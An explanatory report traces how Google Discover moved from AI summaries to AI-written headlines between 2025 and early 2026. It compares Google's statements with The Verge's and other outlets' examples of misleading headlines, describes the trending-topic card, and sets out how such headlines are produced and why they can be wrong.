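# Google Discover's AI-written headlines: from experiment to feature, December 2025 to January 2026

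## What is Google Discover, and when did AI-written text enter it?

Google Discover is a personalised feed of articles and videos that Google shows people on their phones without their having to search. It appears in the Google app, on google.com in a phone's browser and, on some Android phones, one swipe to the right from the home screen. In 2025 Google began adding text written by generative AI to some items in the feed, first short summaries and, by the end of the year, headlines. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound based on patterns in its training material. For example, it can take in an article and write a new headline instead of copying the one on the news site.

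Google started the feed in 2017 and renamed it Discover in September 2018. It announced the new name in *Discover new information and inspiration with Search, no query required*, where it reported more than 800 million users a month. Unlike Google Search, Discover doesn't need a typed query, because Google chooses what to show based on what it knows about the person. According to Google's help page for Android users, this can include the search and browsing history in their Google Account, information about the apps and contacts on their devices, their location history and their home location. Readers can adjust the feed somewhat by following a topic, tapping "like" on a card, telling Google that a topic does not interest them or blocking an outlet, and they can switch off personalised recommendations.

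Discover is a less steady source of readers for an outlet than Search. Google's *Performance report (Discover)*, a help page for people who run websites, attributes the swings partly to Google serving the feed "proactively" and not in response to queries. An outlet can write an article to meet a particular search, but according to Google guidance quoted by Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, it cannot write one to meet Discover's interest matching. The outlet can influence how the article looks once Google has picked it.

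An ordinary Discover card has an image, a headline, the outlet's name, a date and sometimes an excerpt, and tapping it opens the article on the outlet's own site, according to *Google Discover*, a guide by the marketing firm Ion Interactive. Other cards hold videos, sports scores or weather forecasts. Amjadi (2025), in *Catch up with the creators and publishers you care about on Discover*, announced on Google's behalf that posts from X and Instagram and short YouTube videos would join them. Some cards also group several outlets' work, which requires no generated text. By January 2025, Google was sometimes placing further sources for a story beneath the main one, in a carousel or a stack, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discover Feed Showing More Sources For Stories Within Cards* (2025).

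### Where the headline on an ordinary card comes from

The headline on an ordinary card comes from the outlet, but a news page usually has several headlines, and readers see only some of them. The large one appears above the article. The title element, a line of code, supplies the text in the browser tab. The "og:title" tag belongs to a set of tags that Facebook developed to control how a page looks when people share it, and Search Engine Journal explains that the tag's text may differ from the title element. Many pages also include another copy of the title in their structured data, which describes the article in a standard format for machines.

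Google's *Influencing your title links in search results* lists nine sources that Google Search uses for the title link, the clickable title of a search result: the title element, the main visible title, heading elements, the og:title tag, other large and prominent text, the remaining text of the page, the text of links on the page, the text of links that point to it, and structured data about the website. Google chooses the title link automatically and does not make changes by hand for individual sites.

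Google's systems can override a page's title element. For example, if a university's page still has "2020 admissions criteria" in that element but "2021 admissions criteria" in large type on the page, Google may take the date from the visible title. In doing so, it selects and patches words that somebody had already put on the page or in a link to it. The guidance covers Search and "other properties", with Google News as the example, but does not mention Discover, so it supports only a guess about Discover cards.

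Google's advice to publishers about Discover makes sense only if readers see the titles publishers write. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revises Discover Guidelines Alongside Core Update* gives the wording before and after a February 2026 revision. Google used to ask for page titles that "capture the essence of the content" without clickbait. It now asks for "page titles and headlines" that do this, and warns against clickbait in a separate item.

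There is also some indirect technical evidence. Yesilyurt (2026), in *Google Discover Architecture*, analyzed the code of the Google app and found that it looks for a page's title in a fixed order: structured data, og:title, a similar tag for Twitter, and then a generic title tag. If the structured data has a title, the app doesn't check the other sources. Yesilyurt warns that the code on the phone is a snapshot and that Google can change what its servers do at any time. Yesilyurt also found checks for whether a page permits reading aloud and translation, which suggests that some of this code serves parts of the app other than the feed.

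People in publishing act as though the og:title tag matters in Discover. Publive, which makes publishing software, gives editors a separate box for it. Publive's *Google Discover Headline* calls that box the strongest signal editors can send, but says Google's systems make the final decision. In Search Engine Journal's *How And Why Google Rewrites Your Hard-Earned Headlines*, Harry Clarkson-Bennett, search director of The Telegraph, similarly advises outlets that want to try "clickier" headlines in Discover to test them in the og:title tag, where visitors to the page won't see them.

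Outlets were writing more than one headline per story long before this. When Gordon Brown was Britain's prime minister, Oliver reported in *BBC News site introduces dual headlines for SEO* that the BBC would give each story two headlines. (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means making pages easy for search engines to find and rank.) One, of 31 to 33 characters, would appear on the front page and the mobile site, and the other, of up to 55 characters, on the story page and in search results. "Possible counter-bid for Cadbury" could become "Ferrero and Hershey in possible counter-bid for Cadbury". The longer version has room for the names that people search for. The BBC site's editor, Steve Herrmann, explained that a growing number of readers were arriving from search engines, other sites and Twitter, and so never saw the front page.

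At NPR, the American public radio network, a radio item gets a plain headline for the programme's running order, which few people read. If the staff then turn the item into a full web article, they write a second headline for the homepage, social media and news aggregators, and probably spend more time on it, as the editors explained to Castillo (2025) for *The anatomy of an NPR headline*. At The New York Times, a story can have different headlines for the homepage, the app, social media and search. Henry (2026), a former Times journalist, defends the practice in *Why The New York Times (and Others) Changes Headlines So Often* as a way to fit one story to different audiences, but concedes that the writer usually does no more than propose a headline at the start.

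*Guardrails for News Headlining*, Vincent's guide from Santa Clara University's centre for applied ethics, points out that the editor who settles the headline has different incentives from the reporter and may be in a hurry, and that a rushed headline can contradict its own story. Vincent recommends letting reporters see the candidate headlines, and asking the search, newsletter and social media staff for their views only once the misleading ones are gone. The headline on an ordinary Discover card could therefore always differ from the one above the article, and the reporter may have written neither, but both came from the outlet, which could correct them.

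### AI summaries, June to October 2025

A live experiment is a change that a company shows to some of its users so that it can compare their behaviour with that of other users. A feature is a part of the product that the company has launched and means to keep, though it may still adjust the design. Google runs tens of thousands of live traffic experiments every year, according to Columbia Journalism Review. An experiment and a launch can look identical from the outside, so for most changes to Discover, people can tell which they are seeing only if Google says so. When a new kind of item appeared in Discover in October 2025, Gagan Ghotra, who follows changes to the feed, confirmed it with users in several countries but still could not tell whether it was "a test or a rollout", according to his post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced.

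AI summaries in Discover began as a test. On 4 June 2025, the trade site Search Engine Roundtable published *Google Discover Testing Generative AI Summaries*, with screenshots by Scott McNeal of Discover Snoop. They showed a card as it first appeared in the feed and the same card after a tap on "more". Some people described the change as AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search results, coming to Discover. The technique is similar, but an AI Overview responds to a user's query, while an AI summary in Discover appears on a card the user did not ask for.

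On 15 July, Android Authority's *Google Discover wants to summarize your daily news feed* (2025) described the test more fully, using screenshots from another technology site, 9to5Google. The test card replaced the usual single outlet's name and logo with a stack of several outlets' logos, beside a button that should open the list of sources. The summary combined information from those sources, and showed three lines until the reader tapped "See More". Only cards labelled "Trending" had summaries, though Google was trying them on videos too. The image and headline still came from the top article in the list, so generative AI wrote the summary but not the headline.

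That same week, a Google spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the summaries were a new feature for the United States and not a test, according to Engadget's *Google adds AI-generated summaries to Discover*. They were to appear on both Android phones and iPhones, at first for popular subjects such as sport and entertainment, and Google said they would help people decide which pages to visit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discover Officially Gets AI-Generated Summaries* (2025), dated 17 July, quotes the warning on the card, "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", and notes that the list of source articles now opened in a small pop-up instead of filling the screen. The site's writer could not yet get the summaries to appear and assumed that Google was still rolling them out.

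Reports disagree about whether the launched card kept the publisher's headline. In *Google AI summaries start to roll out in Discover in US*, Waugh (2025) wrote on 23 July for Press Gazette, a British trade publication, that users were now seeing a generated summary and a set of logos "instead of seeing headlines from publications". If so, the publisher's headline had disappeared from these cards within about a week of Android Authority's description. The other reports make this unlikely. Search Engine Roundtable found that the launched version looked the same as the test, with a few lines of summary and a disclaimer added, and Engadget described a snippet of text beside the logos without mentioning a missing headline. Waugh was writing about the threat to publishers, for many of whom Discover had become an important source of visits, and seems to have been saying briefly that summaries had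 become prominent rather than describing the whole card. Even in Waugh's account, a summary replaced the headline, and none of the July reports describes a headline written by AI.

On 21 August, Android Authority updated its July article to say that the summaries were now rolling out widely in the "stable branch", the version of the app for ordinary users rather than testers. The update named no country and described no change to the card, so it gives no indication that headlines were also being generated.

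Discover has one other kind of automatic text, which some cards offer as an overview of the outlet or creator behind them. Google's *Discover feed source overview* explains that Google's systems compile these overviews from public sources on the internet and that users can report errors. The overviews are easy to confuse with Discover's other automatic text, but they describe the publisher rather than the news in the item.

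Google took the last step before December on 13 October 2025, when it announced in *New AI-powered features help you connect with web content in Search* (2025) that an "upgraded AI-powered feature" for following trending topics in Discover was now available in the United States, South Korea and India. The card would have "brief previews" that the reader could expand, and links to more material on the web. Google wrote that its testing had found the feature made it easier to catch up on stories from a wide range of publishers and creators, but gave no figures.

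Most of this matches the July card, which also covered trending topics, expanded when tapped and linked to several outlets. "Upgraded" suggests that something changed, but the announcement doesn't specify what. The "brief preview" might be the old AI summary under a new name, or it might include a generated line at the top of the card. The post doesn't use the word "headline". Android Authority's July article is still the most specific account of these cards' headlines from before December, and the card it described used a publisher's headline.

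## What did The Verge report, and how did Google's account change?

The Verge, an American technology news site, brought wide attention to AI headlines in Discover on 2 December 2025. Sean Hollister, a senior editor there, had begun to see familiar outlets' stories in his feed under headlines that the outlets had not written. *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* (Hollister, 2025) quoted nine of these headlines. All nine are four words long, and Hollister inferred that Google was trying to reduce every story to "four words or less".

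Some of the nine headlines were fair. "Origami model wins prize" was accurate, though duller than the original, which mentioned a 14-year-old winner and origami that can hold 10,000 times its own weight. Others were wrong, including the first one Hollister noticed, "Steam Machine price revealed". It appeared on a story from the technology site Ars Technica about a games machine whose maker had not revealed the price.

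Hollister objected to the practice itself as well as to the mistakes. Outlets use headlines to market their work, and Hollister compared Google to a bookstore that replaces the covers of the books it sells. The outlet's name stayed next to the new headline, so readers could easily conclude that the outlet had written it. Readers saw the card's AI warning only after tapping "See more", and the warning did not specify whether AI had produced the headline, the summary or both.

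Google did not dispute the screenshots. Its spokesperson Mallory Deleon told Hollister that they showed "a small UI [user interface] experiment for a subset of Discover users". Deleon said Google was testing a design that "changes the placement of existing headlines" to make it easier to take in a topic's details before following links. The statement did not mention AI. Hollister took the word "experiment" as good news, and guessed that Google would probably not go ahead if enough people complained.

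Other outlets soon covered the story, mostly using The Verge's examples. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) appeared the next day. Its writer took Deleon's statement to mean that the AI headlines would not get a broad release, "at least not in their current state", and asked Google about its plans. The Decoder, a news site about AI, added that clickbait is against Google's own rules for Discover.

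PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours* gave the original headlines of two of the site's articles that Google had relabelled. The writer also complained of a double standard, since Google may demote a site for putting "release date revealed" on an article that reveals no such date. Engadget's *Google Discover is testing AI-generated headlines and they aren't good* included a check by the site's staff, who found publishers' original headlines with AI summaries. This was the design from the summer, so Google was evidently still using it while testing the new one.

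In December, the evidence for AI headlines came mainly from Hollister's screenshots and Google's acknowledgement of them. Hollister is not a neutral party, since The Verge's parent company, Vox Media, is suing Google over its advertising technology, as The Verge disclosed in January. But Google confirmed that the test existed, though Deleon didn't say how large it was. Even a test on one per cent of the audience that Google reported in 2018 would reach eight million people.

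### The weeks between the reports

Hollister returned to the subject on 23 January 2026 in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (Hollister, 2026), writing that Google had "appeared to be backing away from the experiment" but not explaining what had given that impression. One possible reason is that Discover was by then showing Hollister more stories under their publishers' own headlines, which made the AI ones less noticeable.

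Hollister's own examples make it doubtful that Google really retreated. Hollister dated three AI headlines to the weeks between the reports: 26 December (the Steam Machine again), 11 January (a handheld games console) and 20 January (a 3D display). The first came 24 days after the December report, so if Google did pause the test on Hollister's phone, the pause was shorter than that. There may have been no pause at all, because Hollister was picking out striking examples, not keeping a complete log of the feed.

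Other figures from January suggest that AI-written text was already common in Discover. In *Google now prioritising Youtube and X over publishers on Discover*, Ponsford (2026) reported for Press Gazette on 15 January that AI summaries made up 51% of the feed in the United States, Brazil and Mexico, according to the analytics firm Marfeel. Xavi Beumala of Marfeel wrote, "This is not a marginal UI experiment." Ponsford doesn't connect this remark to Deleon's, though it reads like a reply. Marfeel's figure covers AI summaries on cards that promote YouTube videos, and Ponsford gives no separate figure for AI headlines, so Deleon could still have been right that few people saw them.

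### The statement of 23 January 2026

Google's new statement came from another spokesperson, Jennifer Kutz. Kutz wrote that Google had "launched a new feature last year in Discover" to help people explore topics that several websites or creators cover. The feature consisted of an AI overview of the topic, a featured image and links to related stories. Kutz called the text at the top an "overview headline" and denied that it rewrote any one article's headline. Kutz said the feature "performs well for user satisfaction" but gave no figures, and added that Google would "continue to experiment with the UI". Hollister asked for an interview to get a fuller explanation, but Google declined.

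By then, the AI headlines were no longer limited to roughly four words. The ones Hollister quoted in January run from four to seven, counting an ampersand as a word. Hollister saw less of the worst clickbait, but some headlines were still hard to follow, such as "Dispatch sold millions; few avoided romance".

Discover was also showing more publishers' headlines without rewriting them, although it cut many off so early that they were difficult to read. Google's AI did not filter out clickbait written by humans either. For example, it left alone a headline from the entertainment site Screen Rant that advertised a free download of a Star Wars game. According to the article, the game's publisher was giving away a single copy, and only to someone in the United Kingdom.

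Hollister had also started getting AI headlines as push notifications. Tapping one opened Google's chatbot, Gemini, which tried to summarise the news. Hollister thought Google was testing these notifications too, but did not know how many people were getting AI headlines in the feed or as notifications.

There was more independent evidence in January. 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* gave several new examples of misleading headlines, including one on the site's own story about the navigation app Waze. Ben Schoon, who wrote the article, thought Google had obviously refined the feature over the previous couple of months. He also noted that some articles kept their standard headlines while others had no headline at all, something the site had already spotted in 2025.

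### The two statements compared

| | Mallory Deleon, December 2025 | Jennifer Kutz, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google called it | "a small UI experiment" | "a new feature", launched "last year" |
| Who would see it | "a subset of Discover users" | No indication |
| What it involved | A new design that changes "the placement of existing headlines" | An AI overview of a topic, an image and links |
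| Purpose | To make "topic details easier to digest" | To help people "explore topics" and "click through" |
| Results | None | "performs well for user satisfaction" |
| What was still on trial | The new design | "the UI" |

Deleon was explaining Hollister's screenshots and called a design an "experiment", while Kutz called the trending topic card as a whole a "feature". A company can test a new design for a product it launched months earlier, so the two labels don't contradict each other.

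Deleon's wording even suggests that such a card already existed. The new design was supposed to help people with "topic details" before they explored "links from across the web". An ordinary Discover card has neither, because it leads to one article. Google had used similar language in October to announce previews of trending topics with links for exploring the web. Deleon may have been talking about a new layout for those previews, without telling Hollister that the previews were already a feature.

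"Placement of existing headlines" is harder to reconcile with what Hollister saw, because "Steam Machine price revealed" was new text that reversed the point of Ars Technica's headline. Google does seem to have been moving headlines around that autumn, though. Search Engine Roundtable had gathered reports of Discover tests from late October and early November, one of which put titles inside the images.

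The phrase could still be literally true if the design moved the publisher's headline to a less prominent position and put AI text in its place. Deleon would then have described what happened to the publisher's headline but omitted the AI headline, which was the subject of Hollister's complaint. The "existing" headlines may instead have been AI headlines already on the cards, but little evidence supports this. Accounts from before December describe AI summaries but no AI headlines, and 9to5Google dates the extension from summaries to headlines to late 2025. Either way, Deleon's description was incomplete. Kutz's was more informative because it acknowledged an AI overview and gave its headline a name.

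Kutz's statement contains no equivalent of the word "subset", but Kutz did not claim that everyone could now see AI headlines. Google's October announcement had limited the upgraded feature to three countries, and Kutz named no countries. Hollister's evidence comes from one person's feed, so it can't show how many other feeds look like it.

### Did an experiment become a feature?

Most of the coverage in January described the change as a move from experiment to feature. 9to5Google described a test that was "graduating to a standard feature", and Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) also used the verb "graduate". In April, Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) went further, stating that Discover had "officially adopted a policy of headline summarization" in January.

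There are good reasons to think that the experiment led to the feature. Google described the AI headlines as part of an experiment in December, then defended them as part of a feature in January, when Kutz gave no hint that the overview headline was provisional. The phrase "performs well" also suggests that Google had measured performance. Google had relaxed the four-word limit in the meantime, as a company might after learning from a trial. Android Authority's December interpretation was that the headlines would not get a broad release in their current state. That is compatible with this account, since the January versions were different.

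The contrast between a feature and an experiment comes from The Verge's subtitle and from Hollister's summary of Google's position. Kutz did not announce that an experiment had ended, or that Google had approved AI headlines after one, though Google may have told Hollister more than the article quotes. In the published statement, Kutz used "feature" for the whole card and said that it "performs well", so that judgment may be based on the summaries and links as much as on the headline.

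Another interpretation is that the feature had existed since 2025 and Google only ever tested its appearance. The earlier history supports this. People at first thought the AI summaries were a test too, as Waugh reported, until Google confirmed their launch in July 2025. The upgraded version followed in October. Kutz's "last year" fits either date. It would also fit a launch in late December, but Kutz's description of the feature closely matches the one from October.

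Google also keeps testing features after it launches them. On 9 December, a week after The Verge's first report, it held an event for search specialists in Zurich. Solis (2025), in *What we learned about AI, Discover and Shopping from Google*, took from it that Google is "still measuring and experimenting with what they launch". The remark was about AI in Search, but Google has treated Discover the same way. In the weeks before The Verge's report, users recorded tests of larger publisher icons and a new image format, and one saw that Google had removed the notice that the summary was AI-generated. Google was still running tests in September 2026, when Sharma (2026), in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less*, reported on a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview of a topic instead of the publisher's page.

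This interpretation is weak because it treats the headline as part of the layout. Unlike a larger icon or a rounded image, a new headline can change what readers believe happened. None of the descriptions of the card from July to October 2025 includes an AI headline. Even if the card was a launched feature all along, its most contentious part seems to have arrived later, and Google first presented that part as a test.

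The most likely account combines the two. Google launched trending topic cards with AI summaries in 2025, tried AI headlines on some of them late in the year, and by 23 January was treating the AI headline as a normal part of the card while it kept varying the design. This is an inference, but it explains both statements and the mixture of old and new arrangements that Engadget and 9to5Google saw. To confirm it, Google would have to disclose when AI headlines first appeared, what share of users saw them on each date and whether anyone decided to keep them.

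Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* uses the word "reclassified", which is more careful than "graduated" because it means only that the label changed. The word is misleading if it refers to the card, which Google had described as a launched feature since July. It is reasonable for the AI headline, which Deleon had described as part of an experiment and Kutz as part of a feature. But "reclassified" still suggests a decision on a particular day, and we know publicly only that two spokespeople gave the same journalist different answers.

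The same article gives the interval as "about a month from test to reclassified feature", but the two Verge reports are 52 days apart. The shorter figure probably comes from counting December to January as one month. Hollister also referred in January to "last month", which was correct by the calendar. The 52 days don't show how long Google took to decide, since the test had begun before the first report and Google may have decided well before the second. If Kutz meant the version announced on 13 October, the feature was already 50 days old when Deleon called the new design an experiment.

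## Did Google rewrite articles' headlines, or write its own for groups of articles?

In January 2026, Kutz said the AI headline on a trending topic card summarizes what several sites report and is not "a rewrite of an individual article headline". If so, an article included on the card would still have the headline its outlet gave it.

Google's software may well use a dozen articles to write a headline, which would make Kutz's description of the process accurate. But most of the complaints are about what people see. Google puts its headline beside one outlet's name and picture, where an ordinary card has that outlet's headline.

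### The parts of the card

Android Authority published the most detailed description of the card on the same day as Kutz's statement. The table combines that description with what The Verge and 9to5Google found about the disclosure label.

| Part of the card | Where it comes from | What a tap opens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three outlet icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11" | The outlets whose stories Google has grouped | A list of the stories, under their publishers' headlines |
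| Large image | The outlet named first | That outlet's own page |
| AI headline | Google's AI | An AI summary |
| "See more", in the summary | Google | The disclosure label, "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" |

A trending topic card looks very similar to an ordinary card, except that it lacks the Follow button in the top right corner, presumably because there is no single outlet to follow. Readers who know this can spot an AI headline at once, but the missing button does little to warn people who never noticed it on ordinary cards. The number in the label is also unclear. "Android Authority +11" probably means twelve stories, since tapping it opens a list of stories, but it could mean twelve outlets.

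How much readers learn about the headline depends on where they tap. The list behind the disclosure label is the most informative because it shows the headlines the outlets wrote. It also supports Google's case, since Google evidently left those headlines alone. But tapping the image opens the first outlet's article without showing the label, and people who scroll past without tapping don't see it either. Ben Schoon of 9to5Google thought that hiding the label under "See more" made the AI headline look like the one the publisher intended.

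Whether Google "replaced" a headline also depends on what the card had before. In Android Authority's account of the July 2025 test, the card already grouped several outlets but used the top article's headline. If Google started from that design, it replaced a publisher's headline with its own. Perez (2025), in *Google Discover adds AI summaries, threatening publishers with further traffic declines*, described the launched card much as Waugh did, with a summary instead of a headline, and 9to5Google saw some cards in 2025 that had no headline. On cards like those, Google's AI added a headline where there had been none.

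The July test shows that a card about several articles doesn't need an AI headline. Jim Fisher, a PCMag writer whose story Google had relabelled, told Hollister that Google should use the headlines humans wrote. He added that if Google needs a summary, it can use the ones publications already supply to search engines. A neutral heading has some merit, because using one outlet's headline on a card for twelve would present that outlet's angle as if all of them shared it. But Kutz didn't make this argument in the statement, and Google still displays the first outlet's name and picture most prominently.

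### What Google and its critics claim

Android Authority comes closest of the critics to agreeing with Google. It accepted that Google was not replacing individual stories' titles, "strictly speaking", because the AI headlines are for topics that several outlets have covered. But it argued that the distinction makes little difference to the average user, who sees a nonsensical headline linking to an outlet that neither wrote nor approved it.

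Hollister was less willing to accept the distinction. He pointed out in The Verge that although Google may call these cards "trending topics", they look like The Verge's own stories, link to them and use their images. He also complained that nobody was competently checking the AI's facts. This objection applies however many articles the software reads. Whatever Google calls it, a line of text serves as an article's headline if it appears where the headline would be and persuades people to open the article.

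Columbia Journalism Review wrote in April 2026 that the AI headlines "often link to just one story", but gave no count. If it meant that many cards are based on only one article, Google's statement that the headlines reflect "a range of sites" is false for those cards. It may have meant only that the most obvious link leads to a single article, as the image does on the card that Android Authority described.

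Research on AI summaries in Discover fits the weaker interpretation, since a card can draw on several outlets but send the reader to only one of them, or to a video. Marfeel's *Google Discover's Shift to AI, Youtube and X* found that cards with AI summaries display several publishers' logos but typically have one default link. In the United States, 77% of these links went to YouTube and 23% to a publisher. In Brazil and Mexico, all of them went to YouTube.

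In the research, AI-generated entries made up 21.6% of the first five positions in the feed but 82.7% of those after the twentieth, which suggests that people's impressions of Discover depend on how far they scroll. Like Marfeel's 51% figure, these percentages cover AI summaries, not AI headlines.

### What the headlines themselves suggest

An AI headline that shortens the linked article's headline looks like a rewrite. If it contains a detail that the article does not, the AI either invented that detail or took it from another source.

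Several of the examples that Hollister published in December 2025 look like rewrites. Tom Warren's Verge story "How Microsoft's developers are using AI" became "Microsoft developers using AI", which loses the point of the original by dropping "How" and "are". A headline about Hyundai and Kia "lapping the competition" with a record share of the US market became "Hyundai, Kia gain share". "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" appeared on a story from the hardware site Wccftech about one German shop selling more AMD than Nvidia graphics cards in one week, which seems a narrow subject for a trending topic.

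None of this proves that Google worked from one article. Outlets that cover the same news use many of the same words, and other sites may have picked up Wccftech's story. Warren's headline is harder to explain that way because it is about how people work. A dozen outlets are less likely to publish near-identical stories about that than about a product launch.

More of the January examples fit Google's account. One card, headed "Glasses-free 3D tech wows", described Leia's Immensity technology but linked to a TechRadar article about a different company, Visual Semiconductor. Google had probably grouped separate stories about 3D screens. Schoon found a NotebookCheck article about an Anker power bank under a headline about another product. Hollister's own story, which let readers try a 3D demonstration of Lego's Smart Brick, appeared as "Lego Smart Play launches March 1". That is a reasonable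 headline for a group of articles about the product, but a poor one for Hollister's, and the date was no longer news.

The most revealing case is Fisher's PCMag article, which Google linked to under the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban". Fisher explained in the article that the US had not reversed the ban, and warned readers that some other reports had misleading headlines on this point. If Google's AI got the claim from those reports, Kutz was right that Google had not rewritten PCMag's headline. But Google was still citing PCMag's article for a claim the article had set out to correct, whereas a rewrite would at least have been based on what PCMag wrote.

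Google's description therefore fits the January headlines better than the December ones. Google may have changed its method in between, as it changed the length limit, or Hollister may have picked different kinds of mistakes.

### Facts that would settle the dispute

Google could settle the question by disclosing which articles its AI uses to write a headline. If the AI uses only the first outlet's article, Kutz's statement is wrong, even if eleven other stories appear in the list. Google has been more specific about a later test in Search. It told Columbia Journalism Review that AI had generated a new title for a Verge article from text on that article's page. An AI headline in Discover based on only one article would likewise be a new title for that article.

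Researchers could check part of this without Google's help. The label shows how many stories or outlets are in the group, so they could count how often Google puts an AI headline on just one story in a sample of several hundred cards. They could also compare each AI headline with the publishers' headlines in the list. If the AI headlines were consistently closer to the first outlet's headline than to the others, that would suggest Google was mostly rewriting the first outlet's headline. None of The Verge, Android Authority and 9to5Google published such a count in January.

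If a trending topic card replaces an article's ordinary card, the outlet's headline disappears from the feed, even though Google never edited it. The headline still appears if Google shows both cards. Replacement became more plausible in June 2026, when Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*, reported for Press Gazette that Google had started replacing publishers' links in Discover with AI-written posts summarising related stories, though only sporadically so far.

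The Verge's complaint depends on what readers believe, which information about Google's software can't show. Researchers could test this by showing one group a trending topic card and another group the same card with the disclosure label in plain view, then asking both who wrote the headline. If the first group mostly named the outlet and the second mostly named Google, the card's design would be misleading people, and Google could fix it with a more prominent label while keeping AI headlines. If both groups mostly named the outlet, a more prominent label would not be enough.

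### Discover later in 2026

Google kept developing AI-written material for Discover during 2026. The trending topic card had already launched, and in June some users were seeing the posts that Tobitt described. The projects that became public in the autumn were less advanced.

On 18 September, Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, announced a test of the "Dive deeper" button. Readers would find links to related stories, reactions and original reporting below the AI overview. Google would start with videos and try several designs over the following weeks. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google Discover test button sends readers to AI overview, not publisher* that Google did not disclose which countries were in the test, what share of users would see the button or how it would choose the sources.

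Stein's post included a picture of a possible design. The first screen is a card with a video, the headline "Intense heat wave bakes Northern California", a short summary and the button. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Discover Testing Dive Deeper Feature* that this screen also includes the warning about AI. The next screen has a longer overview and a row of articles, with their headlines cut off after a few words. On the last screen, Google divides the topic into smaller stories and describes individual articles in its own words, as in "The Local Tribune highlights cities hit hardest by power outages". Some of the outlets seem to be fictional.

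Those one-line descriptions are closer to rewritten headlines than Kutz's "overview headline" is, because each one represents a particular article. But they are less likely to mislead readers about who wrote them, since a line beginning "The Local Tribune highlights" is plainly someone else's description of the Tribune's work. January's trending topic card had no such wording to distinguish Google's words from the outlet's.

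The test had barely begun when Stein announced it. Damien Andell, co-founder of the Discover analytics service 1492.vision, activated the button within hours and found that it did nothing yet. Andell also found four settings in the code, two for video cards and two for article cards, so Google had at least prepared to try the button on articles, though it might not go ahead.

Google did launch a feature with almost the same name, but outside Discover. Keverenge (2026), in *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode*, reported on 24 November that a "Dive Deeper" section was rolling out in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search. The section puts prominent links to related articles, with pictures and descriptions, below the AI's answers.

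Job listings from October suggest what Google wanted to build next. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported openings on teams that generate and recommend AI content for the feed. Another listing, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, was for a senior designer who would turn Discover into a "proactive, hyper-personalized concierge experience" and expand the use of "AI enabled formats" while "centering human voices and sources". The listings describe goals for future staff and don't specify whether the new content would summarize articles, as the existing cards do, or be more independent of them.

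In November, Business Insider revealed the most ambitious plan after reviewing an internal document on the future of Search. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, had shared the document with some employees in October. The other reports rely on Business Insider's account, and Google would not comment on it, according to Schwartz's *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* (2026). The document covers 2027 and beyond, and most of the published extracts concern Search. *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’* (McNeal, 2026) quotes a passage about Discover in which Google describes "re-inventing" the feed "to be driven by AI". The aim is to let people catch up on what matters to them "even if no one has written about the topic before".

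TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026) takes this to mean that Discover could generate material on topics that publishers haven't covered. Southern (2026), in *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About*, goes a little further, referring to events that no one has written about. The quoted passage also allows a more modest interpretation. According to the document, Google should know each user's interests and projects, so the AI might combine existing articles into a briefing that no outlet would write for just one person, which would still require other people's reporting.

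On either interpretation, the briefing itself would have no publisher's headline for Google to rewrite. Kutz described the AI headline as a title for Google's own overview, and that description would fit such a feed much better than it fits a card with PCMag's article behind it. The plans make it more plausible that in January Google already regarded trending topic cards as its own content. But they are weak evidence of how Google produced the headlines on those cards, because Reid shared the document about nine months later and it describes a product Google had not yet built.

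## How are such headlines made, and why did they go wrong?

Google has published very little about how Discover produces AI headlines, beyond Kutz's statement that they draw on several sites. Nobody outside the company knows for certain which model writes the headlines, how much of each article and what instructions it receives, or whether anyone checks the headlines before users see them.

The model is most likely some version of Gemini, Google's family of large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Google states that AI Overviews in Search "use a customized Gemini model", and the notifications Hollister received opened the Gemini chatbot. Google also told Columbia Journalism Review that it used a large language model for its later headline test in Search. But these are all different products, and neither Deleon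 nor Kutz named a model for Discover.

In the Google app's code, Yesilyurt also found 13 names for types of cluster, the groups that hold Discover's cards. One is "garamondrelatedarticlegrouping", which Yesilyurt takes as a hint that Google can combine separate articles under a shared topic heading. Two others, "deeptrends" and "deeptrendsfable", seem to concern trending topics. Yesilyurt's longer analysis also lists a category called "TRENDING_WITH_LABEL". These names fit Kutz's description of a card about a topic. The label in the last one could be an AI headline, or it could be just the word "Trending", which already appeared on the cards with AI summaries in July 2025.

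Names in code are easy to misread. Yesilyurt first took "EVERGREEN_VIBRANT" for a type of article, then found it was a colour scheme. About 95% of the 87,498 classes (units of code) in the analysis had scrambled names. Google also ranks articles on its own servers, which outsiders can't inspect. It presumably generates the headlines there too, so the app may contain no trace of the process.

### From a group of articles to one line

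Any system that writes one headline for several articles has to follow roughly the same steps. It first groups articles that report the same event, usually by comparing their wording and publication times. It then passes some or all of their text to a language model, with instructions such as a maximum length.

The model generates the headline one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the articles and the headline so far, and the software picks a likely one. A carefully designed system then checks the finished headline against the articles, for example by using a second model to assess whether the articles support it. If they don't, the system can generate another headline or use a publisher's.

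Mistakes can enter at every stage. If the group includes an article about a different event, the headline may combine the two. If the model receives only the opening of each article, the headline can't reflect a correction further down. A tight length limit forces the model to drop words, sometimes including the ones that made the sentence true. Without a final check, these errors reach the reader.

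In October 2026, Google published advice for websites that use AI, in which it explained why generated text is unreliable. According to MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026), Google said that generative models produce whatever wording their training makes probable, rather than looking facts up. Southern (2026), in *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*, reports that Google now wants sites to check AI-generated content, including titles, by hand before publishing it.

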